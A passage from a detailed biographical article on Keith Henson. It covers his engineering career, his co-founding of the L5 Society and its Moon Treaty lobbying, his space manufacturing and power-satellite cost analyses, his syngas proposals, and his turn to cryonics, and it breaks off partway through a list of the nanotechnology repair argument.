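# Keith Henson: engineer, L5 Society co-founder, cryonicist and futurist writer

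## Henson's engineering career and the founding of the L5 Society

Howard Keith Henson, born in 1942, is an American electrical engineer and writer best known for co-founding the L5 Society, a citizens' group that wanted people to live in large rotating habitats in space. Founded in 1975, the society campaigned against a United Nations treaty on the Moon, which the United States never signed, and several of its members later promoted nanotechnology. Henson later worked in cryonics (preserving legally dead people at very low temperature in the hope of reviving them) and designed satellites that would beam solar power to Earth. He also wrote for decades on futurist mailing lists about artificial intelligence and about memes, ideas that spread by copying from person to person.

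Nobody has yet built most of what Henson argued for, so the evidence of his career is mainly written, and the sources vary in reliability. The fullest source on the L5 years is *Reaching for the High Frontier* (Michaud, 1986), a history of American space advocacy. Michaud interviewed Henson, his co-founder and then wife Carolyn Henson (later Carolyn Meinel), their lobbyist, and several people who had fallen out with them. The society's newsletter supplies dates and wording from the time, but it was written to recruit members, so it is poor evidence of how much the society mattered.

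### Training and trade

Henson earned his degree in electrical engineering at the University of Arizona in the 1960s. According to the short biography on IEEE.tv's *Keith Henson* page, he then worked at Burr-Brown Research, a Tucson electronics firm that later became part of Texas Instruments, and after that at his own company, Analog Precision. As a student he worked for a geophysics company, mostly running induced polarization surveys in the western United States and Peru. These surveys send current into the ground and measure how the rock holds and releases charge, which can reveal metal ore. He also wrote programs to reduce the data. In Slashdot's *L5 Society Cofounder Keith Henson Answers Your Questions* (2015), he described himself as one of the few space fans who had "actually worked in mining".

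At Burr-Brown he designed analog circuits, which work with continuously varying voltages. They included oscillators with very low distortion and circuits that multiplied voltages or took a root mean square. His first patent covered a log-antilog multiplier, which turns two voltages into logarithms, adds them, and converts the sum back to get their product, since log *x* + log *y* = log *xy*. The design was "four-quadrant", meaning each input could be positive or negative.

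Henson says that an employer fired him in 1972 because an electronic module for a nuclear power plant fell short of its required mean time between failures and he would not certify it. He has not named the company, and he is the only source for the story. His own firm, Analog Precision, is much better documented. It made computer interface equipment and industrial controls, and the Hensons built it from almost nothing. Mark Hopkins, an economist who became a leading figure in the L5 Society, told Michaud that they "lived like church mice" and put every penny into the business. The firm later provided the society's first office.

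### O'Neill's proposal

The society existed to promote the ideas of Gerard O'Neill, a physicist at Princeton. In the fall of 1969, O'Neill asked a group of his first-year students whether a planet's surface is the right place for an expanding technological civilization. They calculated that a pressurized, rotating steel shell could hold soil and air at diameters of several miles. Rotation presses the inhabitants against the inner wall, which substitutes for gravity. Larger shells need to turn more slowly to produce the same effect, and one four miles across needs roughly one turn every two minutes.

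Launching that much mass from Earth would be hopeless, so O'Neill proposed to get most of it from the Moon, where gravity is weak. An electromagnetic track, the mass driver, would throw lunar material into space. In 1973 George Hazelrigg, an engineer at Princeton, suggested where to put the colonies: L4 and L5, two points on the Moon's orbit, 60 degrees ahead of the Moon and 60 degrees behind it. An object at either point keeps its place relative to Earth and Moon without burning fuel. (Thomas Heppenheimer, an aerospace engineer and early L5 activist, later calculated that a different orbit might serve better, but by then the name had stuck.)

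In 1968, the engineer Peter Glaser proposed that a large satellite could collect sunlight around the clock and beam the energy down to Earth. O'Neill planned to pay for space colonies by having the colonists build these satellites from lunar material and sell the electricity. His summary for Congress, which the society reprinted in *L-5 News* under the lead story *Hudson Institute Predicts Building of Space Colonies* (1975), put the initial cost of power at 15 mils, or 1.5 cents, later falling to 10 mils or less. He wrote that construction could begin as early as 1981 or 1982, with no launcher more advanced than the space shuttle and a simple derivative of it.

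Estimates of the total cost varied widely. In May 1974 O'Neill thought a first colony of 10,000 people would cost $31 billion. In July 1975 he gave Congress a deliberately high figure of $178 billion for the whole project, and a NASA summer study the same year estimated $100 billion. The schedule also depended on the shuttle. Brandt-Erichsen (1994), in *Brief History of the L5 Society*, a history by one of the society's former officers, notes that the most detailed plan, from 1977, assumed that the shuttle would make launches much cheaper and fly 60 times a year, neither of which happened.

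Accounts differ on how Henson learned of O'Neill's ideas. According to Michaud and Brandt-Erichsen, the Hensons learned of them from O'Neill's article in *Physics Today* in September 1974. Another account is that Dan Jones, a physicist who sometimes went rock climbing with Henson, introduced him to the ideas. Both could be true if Jones showed him the article, but there is no source for that. Henson told Michaud that he made at least 500 photocopies of the article.

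### From a conference paper to a society

The Hensons wrote to O'Neill, who was planning a conference at Princeton for May 1975. When his speaker on space farming dropped out, he asked them to step in. The topic was not a side issue, because a colony that imported its food would pay launch costs on every meal. With help from greenhouse specialists at the University of Arizona the couple put together a paper, "Closed Ecosystems of High Agricultural Yield", in a hurry. It went down well, and Carolyn Henson followed it with a rousing speech at the banquet. (Keith Henson wrote papers for two later conferences in the series with Eric Drexler, then a student at MIT.)

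The conference also supplied the names from which the society grew. Gerald Driggers, an aerospace engineer from Alabama, thought the idea needed a newsletter, so he passed around a sign-up sheet and obtained a mailing list that O'Neill's student assistant had compiled. Driggers could not follow through, and the names eventually reached the Hensons. Carolyn Henson then got O'Neill's own list.

In June Richard Hoagland, a promoter of O'Neill's ideas, came to Tucson for interviews and public appearances that she had arranged. He, the Hensons and a few others decided to found a High Frontier Society and quickly incorporated it. Hoagland then left on a fund-raising tour. By August some of the founders wanted to break with Hoagland and change the name. Keith Henson, with O'Neill's approval, chose "L5 Society", and the founders incorporated it that month with him as president. Michaud cites interviews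 with the Hensons for most of this account, which lacks Hoagland's side of the quarrel.

Carolyn Henson used her contacts in Arizona to arrange a meeting between O'Neill and Morris Udall, a congressman then running for president. Udall agreed to support the idea if he got public credit for it, and a member of his committee's staff drafted a letter for him to sign, asking the federal energy research agency to consider a design study costing about $1 million. The letter fills most of the front page of the society's first newsletter, which had four pages, under the headline *Morris K. Udall Gives Support To O'Neill* (*L-5 News*, 1975). The same issue reported a telephone poll in Tucson in which 45 percent of respondents had heard of space colonization, and two-thirds of those favored it. The poll followed two months of local publicity, so it is weak evidence of opinion elsewhere, but O'Neill's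 side had the result entered in his testimony to Congress within days.

The society's stated purposes were to educate the public, pass on news, and raise money for work that public funds did not cover. Membership cost $20, or $10 for students. Keith Henson added the long-range goal of disbanding the society "in a mass meeting at L-5". The society shared its office address with Analog Precision, and the December issue lists both Hensons on the five-member board under the company's name.

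The L5 Society had 126 members at the end of November 1975. In September 1976, the science fiction writer Jerry Pournelle persuaded Keith Henson to speak at a convention in Kansas City. Perhaps 1,500 people heard him, and many joined. Pournelle considered that convention the society's start as a viable organization. Membership reached about 3,000 in the late 1970s and about 9,500 in 1984, by which time it had more than 70 chapters.

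The L5 Society attracted some people with no previous interest in space, including environmentalists and advocates of alternative communities. Timothy Leary, the former psychology lecturer famous for promoting LSD, brought in some early members. Others turned up at the Tucson office with everything they owned. In May 1976 Keith Henson complained in the newsletter about "groupies" whose enthusiasm gave the society a bad name with officials and the press. Nine years later he wrote an essay treating the movement as a kind of religion.

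Keith Henson told Michaud that Carolyn Henson did most of the L5 Society's work even while he was president, so histories that name only him as founder are misleading about who did the work. In 1977 she became the society's second president, on a salary, and served for two years. She enlivened the newsletter, changed "manned" to "piloted" in other people's articles, and set up a service that quickly sent members news of space politics. She also moved the society toward lobbying, which it had avoided for fear of losing its tax exemption. Its first lobbying campaign, in July 1977, was a telephone effort to save NASA's Jupiter probe. The society's leaders thought they had played an important supporting part, but most of the congressional staff and officials Michaud asked thought the effect was marginal at best.

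### The Moon Treaty campaign

The same disagreement came back, with more at stake, over the Moon Treaty. A United Nations committee had negotiated this draft agreement on the use of the Moon and other celestial bodies through the 1970s, and sent it to the General Assembly in July 1979. A 1967 treaty already barred nations from claiming the Moon, and the new one also covered its minerals. Article 11 declared the Moon and its natural resources "the common heritage of mankind" and said that no state, organization or person could own resources still in place. It also committed the parties to set up an international regime once mining was "about to become feasible", partly to ensure an "equitable sharing" of the benefits, with special consideration for developing countries.

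People who hoped to build colonies out of lunar rock saw the treaty as a threat to the whole plan. They expected it to scare off private investors and delay settlement, and many also feared for their freedom in space. Keith Henson wrote that the treaty authorized warrantless searches and made no provision for the civil rights of people in space. He described how, at the start of the campaign, "the space colonists went to war with the United Nations of Earth."

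They needed professional help, and Henson had read about Leigh Ratiner, a Washington lawyer who was lobbying against parts of another United Nations draft, the Law of the Sea treaty. Ratiner had been the chief American negotiator on deep seabed resources for four years. When Carolyn Henson called him in August 1979, he said that defeating the Moon Treaty would cost about $100,000, though it ended up costing less. The society's board was divided. Pournelle reportedly thought the cause was lost, and Edward Finch, an international lawyer, favored the treaty, but the board voted in September to oppose it. Ratiner must have started around the time of the vote or before it, because he testified for the society in the House of Representatives on September 6.

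Ratiner's argument, in Ratiner (1979), *Moon Treaty Attacked in Testimony to House*, concerned the phrase "common heritage" and had little to do with colonies. He said the phrase had first appeared in a 1970 United Nations declaration on the seabed, and that nine years of negotiation had since shown that most governments took it to mean common property. Common property required an international body to dispose of it, and the seabed draft gave supreme authority within that body to an assembly in which each nation had one vote. No company could mine without the body's permission. The draft guaranteed no country a seat on the body's executive council, even the few that had the technology, and it limited production regardless of market demand. Because the Moon Treaty used nearly the same words, Ratiner expected the same regime to follow.

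Roberts Owen, the State Department's legal adviser, gave the reply at Senate hearings the following summer, published as *The Moon Treaty* (1980). He said the drafters had added a clause stating that "common heritage" finds its expression in the treaty's provisions, so that the phrase would not carry the meaning it had for the seabed. The treaty obliged its parties to negotiate in good faith, perhaps 15 or 30 years later, and any country that disliked the result could stay out. Meanwhile, American companies would keep their legal right to mine.

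Owen's reading seems stronger as law, but the treaty's critics were making a political forecast. They predicted that most governments at a future conference would point to the familiar words and insist on the familiar regime, and that no company would invest heavily while that question was open. Owen reported this view fairly and did not try to refute it. Ratiner proposed that the United States refuse to sign until the United Nations committee agreed on a protocol defining the phrase. According to *L5 News*' *Moon Treaty Hearings* (1980), when the subcommittee's chairman asked whether the State Department could obtain a good definition, Ratiner said no.

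The lobbying was quick. Ratiner briefed a group of volunteers, notably Drexler and Chris Peterson, who explained the case to staff in congressional offices while other members telephoned and wrote letters. Keith Henson nominally headed the effort, but Michaud calls Carolyn Henson its engine. Ratiner then took a draft letter to the staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. In November 1979 its chairman, Frank Church, and its senior Republican, Jacob Javits, wrote to Secretary of State Cyrus Vance opposing the treaty. According to *Editor's Notes*, a column in *Reason*, a libertarian magazine that opposed the treaty, they wanted the American delegation to vote to send the text back to committee. The American delegate voted for the text instead. The State Department nevertheless suspended action on signing, and an interagency group began a review.

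By early 1980 *Reason* was quoting Carolyn Henson's estimate of a "90 percent chance" of beating the treaty. *Moon Treaty Update* (Carolyn Henson, 1980) reported that only Chile and France had signed and that no member of Congress had publicly supported it. The review was due to finish in May. In July Owen told the Senate that he expected no decision until the next year, and the United States never signed. Summaries that describe a Senate defeat are therefore slightly inaccurate, because the Senate could not vote on ratification until the government had signed the treaty.

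Some biographies also say that Henson testified to Congress in 1980. The witness list for the Senate hearings of July 29 and 31 includes Ratiner for the society, accompanied by Driggers, by then its president. Henson is not listed as a witness or as a contributor of additional letters and statements. He may have spoken at another hearing, but these were the main ones on the treaty that year, and it is more likely that later writers mistakenly attributed the society's testimony to him.

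The L5 Society's leaders called the outcome the first major political victory of the new space groups. In the newsletter's report on the hearings, the office of Ratiner, the society's paid lobbyist, wrote that anyone in Washington would give "L-5ers" all the credit for the government's hesitation. Michaud concluded that members of Congress, and Ratiner too, opposed the treaty mainly because of the Law of the Sea. They wanted to protect seabed mining and had no particular interest in settling space. Heppenheimer told Michaud that the society was "the tail on a very large dog".

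The documents from the time mostly support Michaud's account. Ratiner's House testimony is almost entirely an argument about the seabed. John Breaux, the treaty's steadiest opponent in the House, chaired the subcommittee on fisheries and said his worry was a moratorium on seabed mining. The treaty's supporters were few and had no organization. Brandt-Erichsen, who ranks the campaign among the society's best successes, concedes that nobody was lobbying for the treaty.

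Still, the L5 Society probably did start the fight, though others had the power to act on its warning. Its members had read the treaty in 1978, before the mining interests took it up, and they found and paid the one lobbyist who could connect the treaty with the seabed. Ratiner said he was more credible because he had citizens with a principle behind him, and not only companies with money at stake. *Time*'s *Moon treaty stirs a storm* also described aerospace companies and members of Congress as echoing the society's doubts.

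### Power satellites, O'Neill and the merger

In 1980 the society ran a second campaign, over power satellites, without such allies. NASA and the Department of Energy had been studying the satellites since 1977, at a cost of about $25 million. In January 1980 the Carter administration left the $5.5 million needed to continue the studies out of its budget. For the L5 Society this was worse than the Moon Treaty, because selling power was the only plausible way to pay for a colony.

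Hopkins organized a phone tree in which 500 to 700 volunteers each called other members, who then called or wrote to Washington. Ratiner and a team that again included Drexler visited congressional staff. One Senate aide said he was constantly pressed about the issue for a week, and his senator changed sides. The supporters won in both committees that authorize spending, then lost when a House appropriations subcommittee refused the money.

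This time the society faced organized opposition, which by Hazelrigg's account included the major energy companies and advocates of fusion power inside the Department of Energy. Environmentalists who wanted small, local solar power also disliked the scheme, and people on Capitol Hill called the satellites "bird-fryers". The department's own study, finished that summer, found that power satellites might be an option after 2000 but that the country's existing choices looked adequate. A year later the National Academy of Sciences advised against spending anything on their development for a decade. The society lost, even though it had the same lobbyist and more callers than before. This fits Michaud's reading of the earlier victory, although the comparison is not exact, because getting Congress to spend money is harder than getting it to object to a treaty.

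After the defeat, members lost much of their confidence that they would see colonies soon. Driggers, president since November 1979, had already turned the society toward a nearer goal, a space station, and it mentioned colonies less and less in its literature. The Hensons were no longer in charge. Keith Henson worked around the country in the computer industry and in 1984 returned to Tucson to run Analog Precision again.

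O'Neill had kept away from them long before that. Driggers said the rift was deep by 1976, only a year after O'Neill had approved the society's name. Michaud attributes it to worry about bad publicity and doubts about how the Hensons ran things; many people who dealt with the couple found them abrasive. In *Interstellar Visioneers*, a review of a book by the historian Patrick McCray, Cooper (2013) gives more weight to Leary and his ties to senior members. Henson said O'Neill wanted more control over the idea than anyone could have. In a 1984 interview, O'Neill referred to the society's founders as "those people in Arizona".

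The L5 Society merged with the National Space Institute, a larger and more conventional group founded by the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, to form the National Space Society. Some accounts date the merger to 1986, but 1987 is better supported. Brandt-Erichsen and the National Space Society's *L5 News* archive both give 1987, and the archive shows the newsletter running until April of that year. The confusion probably arose because the institute, according to *The History of the National Space Society*, announced its change of name before the merger.

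## Designs and cost estimates for industry and solar power in space

O'Neill's plan required building factories in orbit before selling any electricity. In the late 1970s Henson worked on how those factories could form metal and get rid of heat. From 2007 he worked on power satellites that would be launched from Earth, without the lunar mines and colonies. Nobody has built any of this hardware, and a patent shows only that an examiner found an idea new enough to protect. The cost estimates are easier to judge because anyone can redo the arithmetic.

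### Building with metal vapor

Henson and Drexler proposed making metal structures in orbit by boiling metal in a solar furnace and letting the vapor condense on a balloon of the right shape. This would avoid the need for machines that roll, stamp or cut metal, which are heavy for the amount they produce and wear out dies and cutters that would have to be brought from Earth. They presented the idea at Princeton in May 1977, and their paper, "Vapor-phase Fabrication of Massive Structures in Space", was published in *Space Manufacturing Facilities 2* (Grey, 1977). They patented the method as *Method for processing and fabricating metals in space* (patent number 4,480,677).

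The furnace has two chambers with a graphite wall between them. A mirror focuses sunlight through a sapphire window onto the wall, and the heat passes to the second chamber, where steel or aluminum boils at around 2,500 K. The wall keeps metal vapor from coating the window and the mirror. Argon flows slowly through the first chamber at low pressure. It sweeps evaporated carbon away from the window, slows the loss of graphite, and balances the pressure of the metal vapor so that the hot wall does not gradually bend. Molten metal would attack the graphite, so surface tension and a magnetic coil hold the metal clear of the walls, a method that is practical only in free fall.

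Metal enters the furnace as a rod and leaves through a slot as a fan-shaped beam of vapor. The vapor lands on a rotating plastic balloon, whose temperature controls the grain of the deposited metal and therefore its strength. The method can also deposit alloys. When the furnace is running steadily, the vapor must have the same composition as the rod, because nothing else goes in or out.

In the 1976 abstract *Design of Equipment for Vapor Phase Processing of Metals*, Drexler and Henson estimated that a furnace that boiled 10 kg of iron per second would weigh 250 tons, including 190 tons of mirror. It would process its own mass in about seven hours, and more than 1,000 times its mass in a year. They had not yet worked out how to hold the molten metal, how to join the furnace's parts, or how long the graphite would last.

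Other designers were already considering the method. *Structures by Vacuum Vapor Fabrication*, an appendix to NASA's 1975 summer study, estimated that less than 1,500 tons of equipment could form a 300,000-ton colony in a year. (It gives the mirror's mass as 740 tons, but its figures for area and weight imply 74.) *A Systems Design for a Prototype Space Colony*, an MIT study from 1976, rejected vapor deposition. The MIT group admitted they did not know the technique well, but they saw no way to harden the deposited metal by working or heat treatment, and thought it would be difficult to attach anything to the inside of the hull.

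The patent addresses the second objection by leaving clean metal surfaces exposed on the internal parts so that the new layer will bond to them. The first objection is harder to dismiss. NASA's appendix compared vapor-deposited metal to rolled and annealed sheet, which is usable but fairly soft, and called for experiments on the alloys a colony would need.

### Carrying heat away with dust

A factory or colony in space can lose heat only by radiating it. Henson and Drexler estimated that 10,000 colonists growing their own food would need a radiator of about a square kilometer. If a gas carries the heat across the radiator, it needs fairly high pressure, because the amount of heat it can carry is proportional to its mass. High pressure requires thick walls, and every micrometeoroid puncture lets out gas that is expensive to replace.

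*Gas Entrained Solids* (Henson and Drexler, 1979) proposed using fine dust carried by thin gas as a heat-transfer fluid. A patent followed, number 4,759,404, titled *Heterodensity heat transfer apparatus and method*. A blower drives the mixture past a heat exchanger, where it warms up, and then through a broad, thin radiator. Rock dust holds about as much heat per kilogram as oxygen does, but adds almost nothing to the pressure. At 1 percent of atmospheric pressure, a cubic meter of oxygen weighs about 13 grams, so adding a kilogram of dust lets it carry roughly seventy times as much heat. In free fall the blower only has to keep the dust moving, while on Earth it would also need a lot of power to keep that much dust aloft.

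Both ingredients could come from the Moon, as ground-up soil and oxygen extracted from rock. The drawbacks are wear and static electricity. To reduce wear, the inventors suggested rubber-coated blower blades, gentle bends and speeds below a few tens of meters per second. To control static, they suggested mixing in a radioactive source whose emissions would let the charge leak away. The detailed thermal and cost analysis appeared in L5 News in July and August 1979, so its main readers already wanted space colonies.

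In a later NASA study of a related device, Chubb (1987) calculated that, at about one megawatt, a gas-and-particle radiator would weigh 31 percent less than one using heat pipes. The particles in that design radiate directly through a transparent window, so the result supports the general idea of using dust more than it supports Henson and Drexler's version.

### The cost rule

The two inventors wrote in their metals patent that power satellites seemed only marginally economic if every part had to be launched from Earth. But *Space Solar Power Review Vol 3 Num 2 1982* (1982) carried a strong objection to using lunar material instead: a great many inventions, of which the metal furnace would be one, had to work reliably before the project earned anything.

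Congress was already arguing about cost before the 1980 funding defeat. L5 News (1978), in a report on a Senate hearing, quoted Senator James Abourezk, who cited a cost of $1.5 trillion and feared an enormous investment in an uneconomical project. Representative Ronnie Flippo, who had introduced the House bill to increase funding, called talk of trillions "unfounded, unfair, misleading, and downright ludicrous".

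When Henson took up Earth-launched satellites, he set a target price for power and calculated how much the system could cost to build. Coal power cost about 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, so he aimed for 3. Sunlight is free, so the price depends mainly on the cost of building the system. He divided the capital cost per kilowatt by 80,000 to get the price per kilowatt-hour. Henson (2015), in *Power Satellites as Cheap Solution to Energy, Carbon and Climate*, the abstract of a seminar at a US government climate laboratory, gives this rule as one cent for every $800 invested. A price of 3 cents therefore allows a capital cost of $2,400 per kilowatt.

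The figure of 80,000 is about ten years of output, since a kilowatt of capacity running a little over 90 percent of the time delivers around 8,000 kWh a year. Under the rule, each year's sales therefore bring in 10 percent of the capital cost, which has to cover both maintenance and the investors' return. Henson told Slashdot readers that he had allowed for annual maintenance at 10 percent of the cost of the parts. By his figures, that is roughly $90 of the $240 that a kilowatt would earn each year. The other $150 would repay $2,400 over 30 years at an interest rate just under 5 percent, which is low for an untried technology.

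He divided the $2,400 per kilowatt into $200 for the rectenna (the ground antenna that turns the microwave beam back into electricity), $900 for the satellite's parts, and $1,300 for lifting them. He assumed 6.5 kg of satellite for each kilowatt delivered, which allows $200 per kilogram for lifting the parts to geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 km up, where a satellite stays above the same point on the equator. In 2015 he put the going rate at $20,000 per kilogram.

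### Spaceplanes and lasers

Henson's plan to cut the price a hundredfold relied on Skylon, a spaceplane that the British company Reaction Engines was designing. Its engines would burn hydrogen with oxygen from the air during the first part of the climb, then switch to oxygen from a tank. In his abstract, Henson cites a projected cost of $120 per kilogram to low orbit if the fleet made 10,000 flights a year. Electric rockets powered by microwaves beamed from the ground would take the parts the rest of the way for under $70 per kilogram.

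Another version used large lasers to heat the spaceplane's propellant. Hotter exhaust leaves faster, so a vehicle needs less propellant and can carry more cargo. Henson hoped this would bring the cost down to about $100 per kilogram. In the financial model on *Laser propulsion*, a page on the small public wiki HTYP, the cargo delivered to high orbit rises from 2 percent of takeoff mass to 15 percent as more lasers come into use. The project needs almost $140 billion before sales begin to repay it. About half of that is for 3.5 GW of lasers at $20,000 per kilowatt. By year 12, the project has built 69 satellites of 5 GW each and recovered its investment by selling them at $1,600 per kilowatt, a price low enough for power at 2 cents per kilowatt-hour.

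The model has at least one error. It assumes 72 flights a day by vehicles that last about 500 flights each, which would wear out more than four vehicles a month, but it allows for only three replacements. This would not ruin the plan. More fundamentally, the low launch cost depends on making 10,000 flights a year. Only a power satellite program would need that many, so investors would have to commit to the whole program before anyone knew whether the flights could be that cheap.

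Reaction Engines went into administration, a British form of insolvency, in October 2024 without having built a Skylon. Rockets had become cheaper, but not by nearly enough. SpaceX's 2024 list price for a Falcon 9 was about $70 million for 5.5 tons to a transfer orbit, or nearly $13,000 per kilogram, and a satellite still has to climb from there to geosynchronous orbit under its own power. At that price, by Henson's rule, the electricity would cost more than a dollar per kilowatt-hour.

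### Objections and replies

Several Slashdot readers objected to the launch price. One wrote that assuming $200 per kilogram amounted to ignoring launch costs. Henson replied that this was "design to cost," meaning that the market would require $200 and the project would not happen if nobody could reach it. He thought conventional rockets might eventually get down to $2,000, but calculated that power would then cost 17.6 cents, for which he saw no market. This is a fair defense of the method, but it means his estimate describes the conditions the project needs, without evidence that they will be met.

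Another reader brought up Elon Musk, who had said of space solar power, "I wish I could stab that bloody thing through the heart." Musk objected to the energy lost in converting sunlight to electricity, then to microwaves and back. Henson thought Musk was right to reject the idea at the prices SpaceX could reach, but for the wrong reason. He pointed out that hydroelectric power is very cheap even though it uses a tiny fraction of the sunlight that lifted the water.

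Another suggestion was to begin with customers who already pay a great deal for power, such as remote army bases. Henson replied that microwaves spread too much. The width of the spot on the ground is roughly the wavelength times the distance, divided by the width of the transmitter. A 5 cm wave from a transmitter 1 km wide spreads to about 2 km by the time it reaches Earth, so a small customer would need a huge antenna at both ends. Lasers can make a small spot, but clouds block them. He also rejected a demonstration satellite, arguing that one launched on expendable rockets would cost more than setting up the cheap transport system and building half a dozen satellites.

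Competition from solar panels on the ground has changed the most since then. In 2015 Henson argued that ground plants sell power about 20 percent of the time and satellites more than 90 percent, so satellite power would be cheaper by almost the same ratio. Ten years later he quoted a price of 1.35 cents per kilowatt-hour for the cheapest ground solar power. By his own rule, a satellite selling power at that price could cost no more than $1,080 per kilowatt. Its parts and rectenna would use up all of that, leaving nothing for the launch.

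That comparison is with daytime power. Peter Garbuz, who took part in a 2026 email discussion with Henson, put solar power with batteries at 4 to 12 cents wholesale. If that is right, steady power from orbit at 3 cents would still sell. But power satellites now have to compete with solar panels and storage, so meeting Henson's target of undercutting coal is no longer enough.

### Energy payback

Henson said that a power satellite would generate as much energy as its launch used in a little over two months. When a blog reader called this rubbish in June 2023, Henson (2023) sent the calculation to Power Satellite Economics, an email group, and asked for corrections. SpaceX's largest rocket burns about 4,600 tons of methane and liquid oxygen to put 100 tons into orbit. He took a third of the propellant to be methane, or 15.3 kg for each kilogram lifted. If the satellite weighs 6.5 kg per kilowatt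 of capacity, launching each kilowatt takes about 100 kg of methane, which contains 1,540 kWh. One kilowatt of capacity would deliver that much energy in 64 days.

The mistake is in the third, where Henson wrote that each molecule of methane (CH₄) burns with two molecules of oxygen but counted the mass of only one. Methane has a molecular mass of 16 and oxygen 32, so methane is 16 parts in 80 of the mixture by mass, or a fifth. Real engines use slightly more methane, about 1 kg for every 3.6 kg of oxygen. Henson also noted that the propellant for reaching high orbit might raise the mass to 10 kg per kilowatt.

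| Methane as a share of propellant | Payback at 6.5 kg/kW | Payback at 10 kg/kW |
|---|---|---|
| One third (Henson) | 64 days | 98 days |
| One fifth (complete combustion) | 38 days | 59 days |
| 1 part in 4.6 (typical engine) | 42 days | 64 days |

The most realistic combination happens to give his original answer. He added that a power plant could turn at most 60 percent of the methane's energy into electricity, so the payback is even shorter when measured by the electricity the methane could have generated.

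He was less accurate about manufacturing, writing that making the parts takes little energy compared with lifting them and that even aluminum adds only about 1 percent. Smelting a kilogram of aluminum takes around 14 kWh of electricity. Lifting it takes 236 kWh by his figures and 142 kWh with the methane corrected, so smelting adds between 6 and 10 percent. Solar cells take more energy to make. An ordinary panel on the ground produces power about a fifth of the time and takes very roughly a year to repay the energy used to make it. In the constant sunlight of high orbit, repayment would still take about two months, and longer after losses in the beam. For a satellite made of ordinary panels, manufacturing could take more energy than the launch. The total payback time would probably still be well under a year, and cost is a much bigger obstacle than energy.

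### Storing sunlight in syngas

Henson has since worked on making ground solar power more useful. In *Ground power*, Henson (2025) proposed using surplus electricity to heat trash or coal in steam. This produces syngas, a mixture of carbon monoxide and hydrogen that can be stored underground, burned in a turbine or made into diesel. He acknowledged that ground solar would compete with power from space if this process solved the problem of intermittent supply.

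The reaction C + H₂O → CO + H₂ absorbs 131 kJ per mole, or 3.03 MWh per metric ton of carbon. The resulting gas holds 13.1 MWh, which Henson called an energy gain of over 4. Most of this energy was already in the carbon, which releases about 9.1 MWh per ton when burned directly. The electricity adds 3.03 MWh, and the last megawatt-hour comes from boiling the water, for which Henson allowed only 0.33 MWh. He apparently divided the plant's average steam power by its peak rate of carbon use. In *Coal power through syngas* (Henson, 2026), he gave higher figures of just under 1 MWh for boiling the water and about 4 MWh for the total input.

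His example was a landfill at Sylmar, near Los Angeles. Its 9,000 tons of daily trash, plus 4,500 tons of coal, would make 17,000 barrels of diesel a day, worth about $620 million a year. Coal and power would cost $241 million a year, which leaves $379 million (Henson wrote $405 million). The uncertain part is the electric furnace, which would draw 3 GW at its peak, about 60 times as much as any existing induction furnace. He also warned that a large leak of stored syngas could kill many people, because about a third of it would be carbon monoxide.

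In the 2026 discussion, Henson claimed that gasifying coal first would give 6 MWh of electricity per ton, about three times the 2.2 MWh from burning it. Geoffrey Landis, a physicist and science fiction writer, could not reconcile the numbers. The 2.2 MWh implied fuel holding 5.5 MWh per ton, but carbon monoxide has only 72 percent of the energy of the carbon it came from, and Henson was getting 6.5 MWh from that gas alone. Henson was probably comparing a ton of ordinary coal with a ton of pure carbon. With pure carbon in both cases, burning gives about 3.6 MWh and gasifying gives 6 to 7.9 MWh, or 1.6 to 2.2 times as much. Henson missed this in his reply to Landis, which quoted an AI-generated search summary that treated all 2.5 tons of the gas as carbon monoxide.

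Simon Quellen Field, another participant, objected that the scheme wasted 4 MWh of good electricity to get 6 back. That is too harsh, because the scheme recovers some of the electricity. For the 4 MWh put in, it yields at least 2.4 MWh more than burning the same carbon would, before any losses in the furnace. Field also argued that renewable power should replace coal directly, and that better transmission lines would be a cheaper way to do it. Henson answered that grids already throw away surplus solar and wind power at times, and said he would support a better method if someone showed him one, but neither of them gave the figures needed to settle the dispute.

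### Power and data centers in orbit

By 2026 Meta had signed a contract with Overview Energy, which plans to collect sunlight in high orbit and beam it to existing solar farms as near-infrared light. *Zuckerberg says Meta will beam sunlight from space to power AI data centers* (Clark, 2026) started a discussion of the deal on Power Satellite Economics. Mark Sonter, an asteroid-mining consultant, explained there that ordinary silicon panels absorb light at this wavelength, about 1,000 nanometers, and that the satellites were apparently meant to be small enough for a Falcon 9. Light at this wavelength spreads far less than microwaves do. Paul Jaffe, who works for Overview but was writing in a personal capacity, added that using existing solar farms avoids building rectennas and then waiting about five years for a grid connection.

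This is very different from Henson's plan. It can start small, which he thought impossible with microwaves. But clouds block near-infrared light too, which is the weakness he saw in lasers in 2015. Sonter thought it might work if the satellites were powerful enough and launches cheap enough.

John Clark argued that power satellites make economic sense only if the power is used in space, for example by a data center, because sending it to the ground had always been the weakest part of the idea. Jaffe replied that people on Earth will still need energy, and that data centers use a tiny share of it. Clark countered that data centers used 4.4 percent of US electricity in 2024.

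A few months earlier, Henson had given his view of orbital data centers in a thread that Clark (2025) started with *Does It Make Sense To Put Data Centers In Space?* Henson asked the founder of a space startup, who had joined the thread, how he would deal with debris. In the later versions of Henson's own plan, workers would assemble each power satellite in low orbit, and electric engines would then raise it to high orbit over about a month. His model showed space junk hitting it about 40 times on the way. Dodging the debris, as SpaceX's Starlink satellites do, would use a lot of propellant.

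The objection is serious for any structure that large, and more so for a data center that stays in low orbit for years. It is weaker against a swarm of small satellites, which might take as many hits in total but would lose only one satellite at a time. The founder did not reply. Earlier in the same thread, Paul Werbos, a former US Senate staffer, had written that no space power scheme could yet compete on cost with the cheapest energy on the ground.

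## Cryonics at Alcor and the early nanotechnology circle

Henson joined Alcor, a cryonics organization in southern California, in 1985. Drexler, his co-author on the metal furnace and the dust radiator, had convinced him that machines smaller than a cell would one day repair frozen tissue molecule by molecule. In *MegaScale Engineering and Nanotechnology*, Henson (1989) wrote that this prospect turned cryonics from a long shot into something that needed only "the faith of Goddard". Robert Goddard, the rocket pioneer, knew from calculation that the Moon was within reach long before anyone could build the rocket.

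### The repair argument

Nobody can thaw a frozen human being and restore them to life. Drexler's argument was that this might not matter, provided the freezing left enough of the brain's structure for later machines to work from. It has five steps:

1. Memory and personality depend on the physical structure of the brain.
2. Tissue kept in liquid nitrogen, at −196°C, barely changes for centuries.
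3. A brain that has gone through the procedure still holds enough structure for someone to work out its original state.
4. Machines that can examine and move molecules could restore that state.
5. Someone will keep the patient cold until then, and will want to do the repair.

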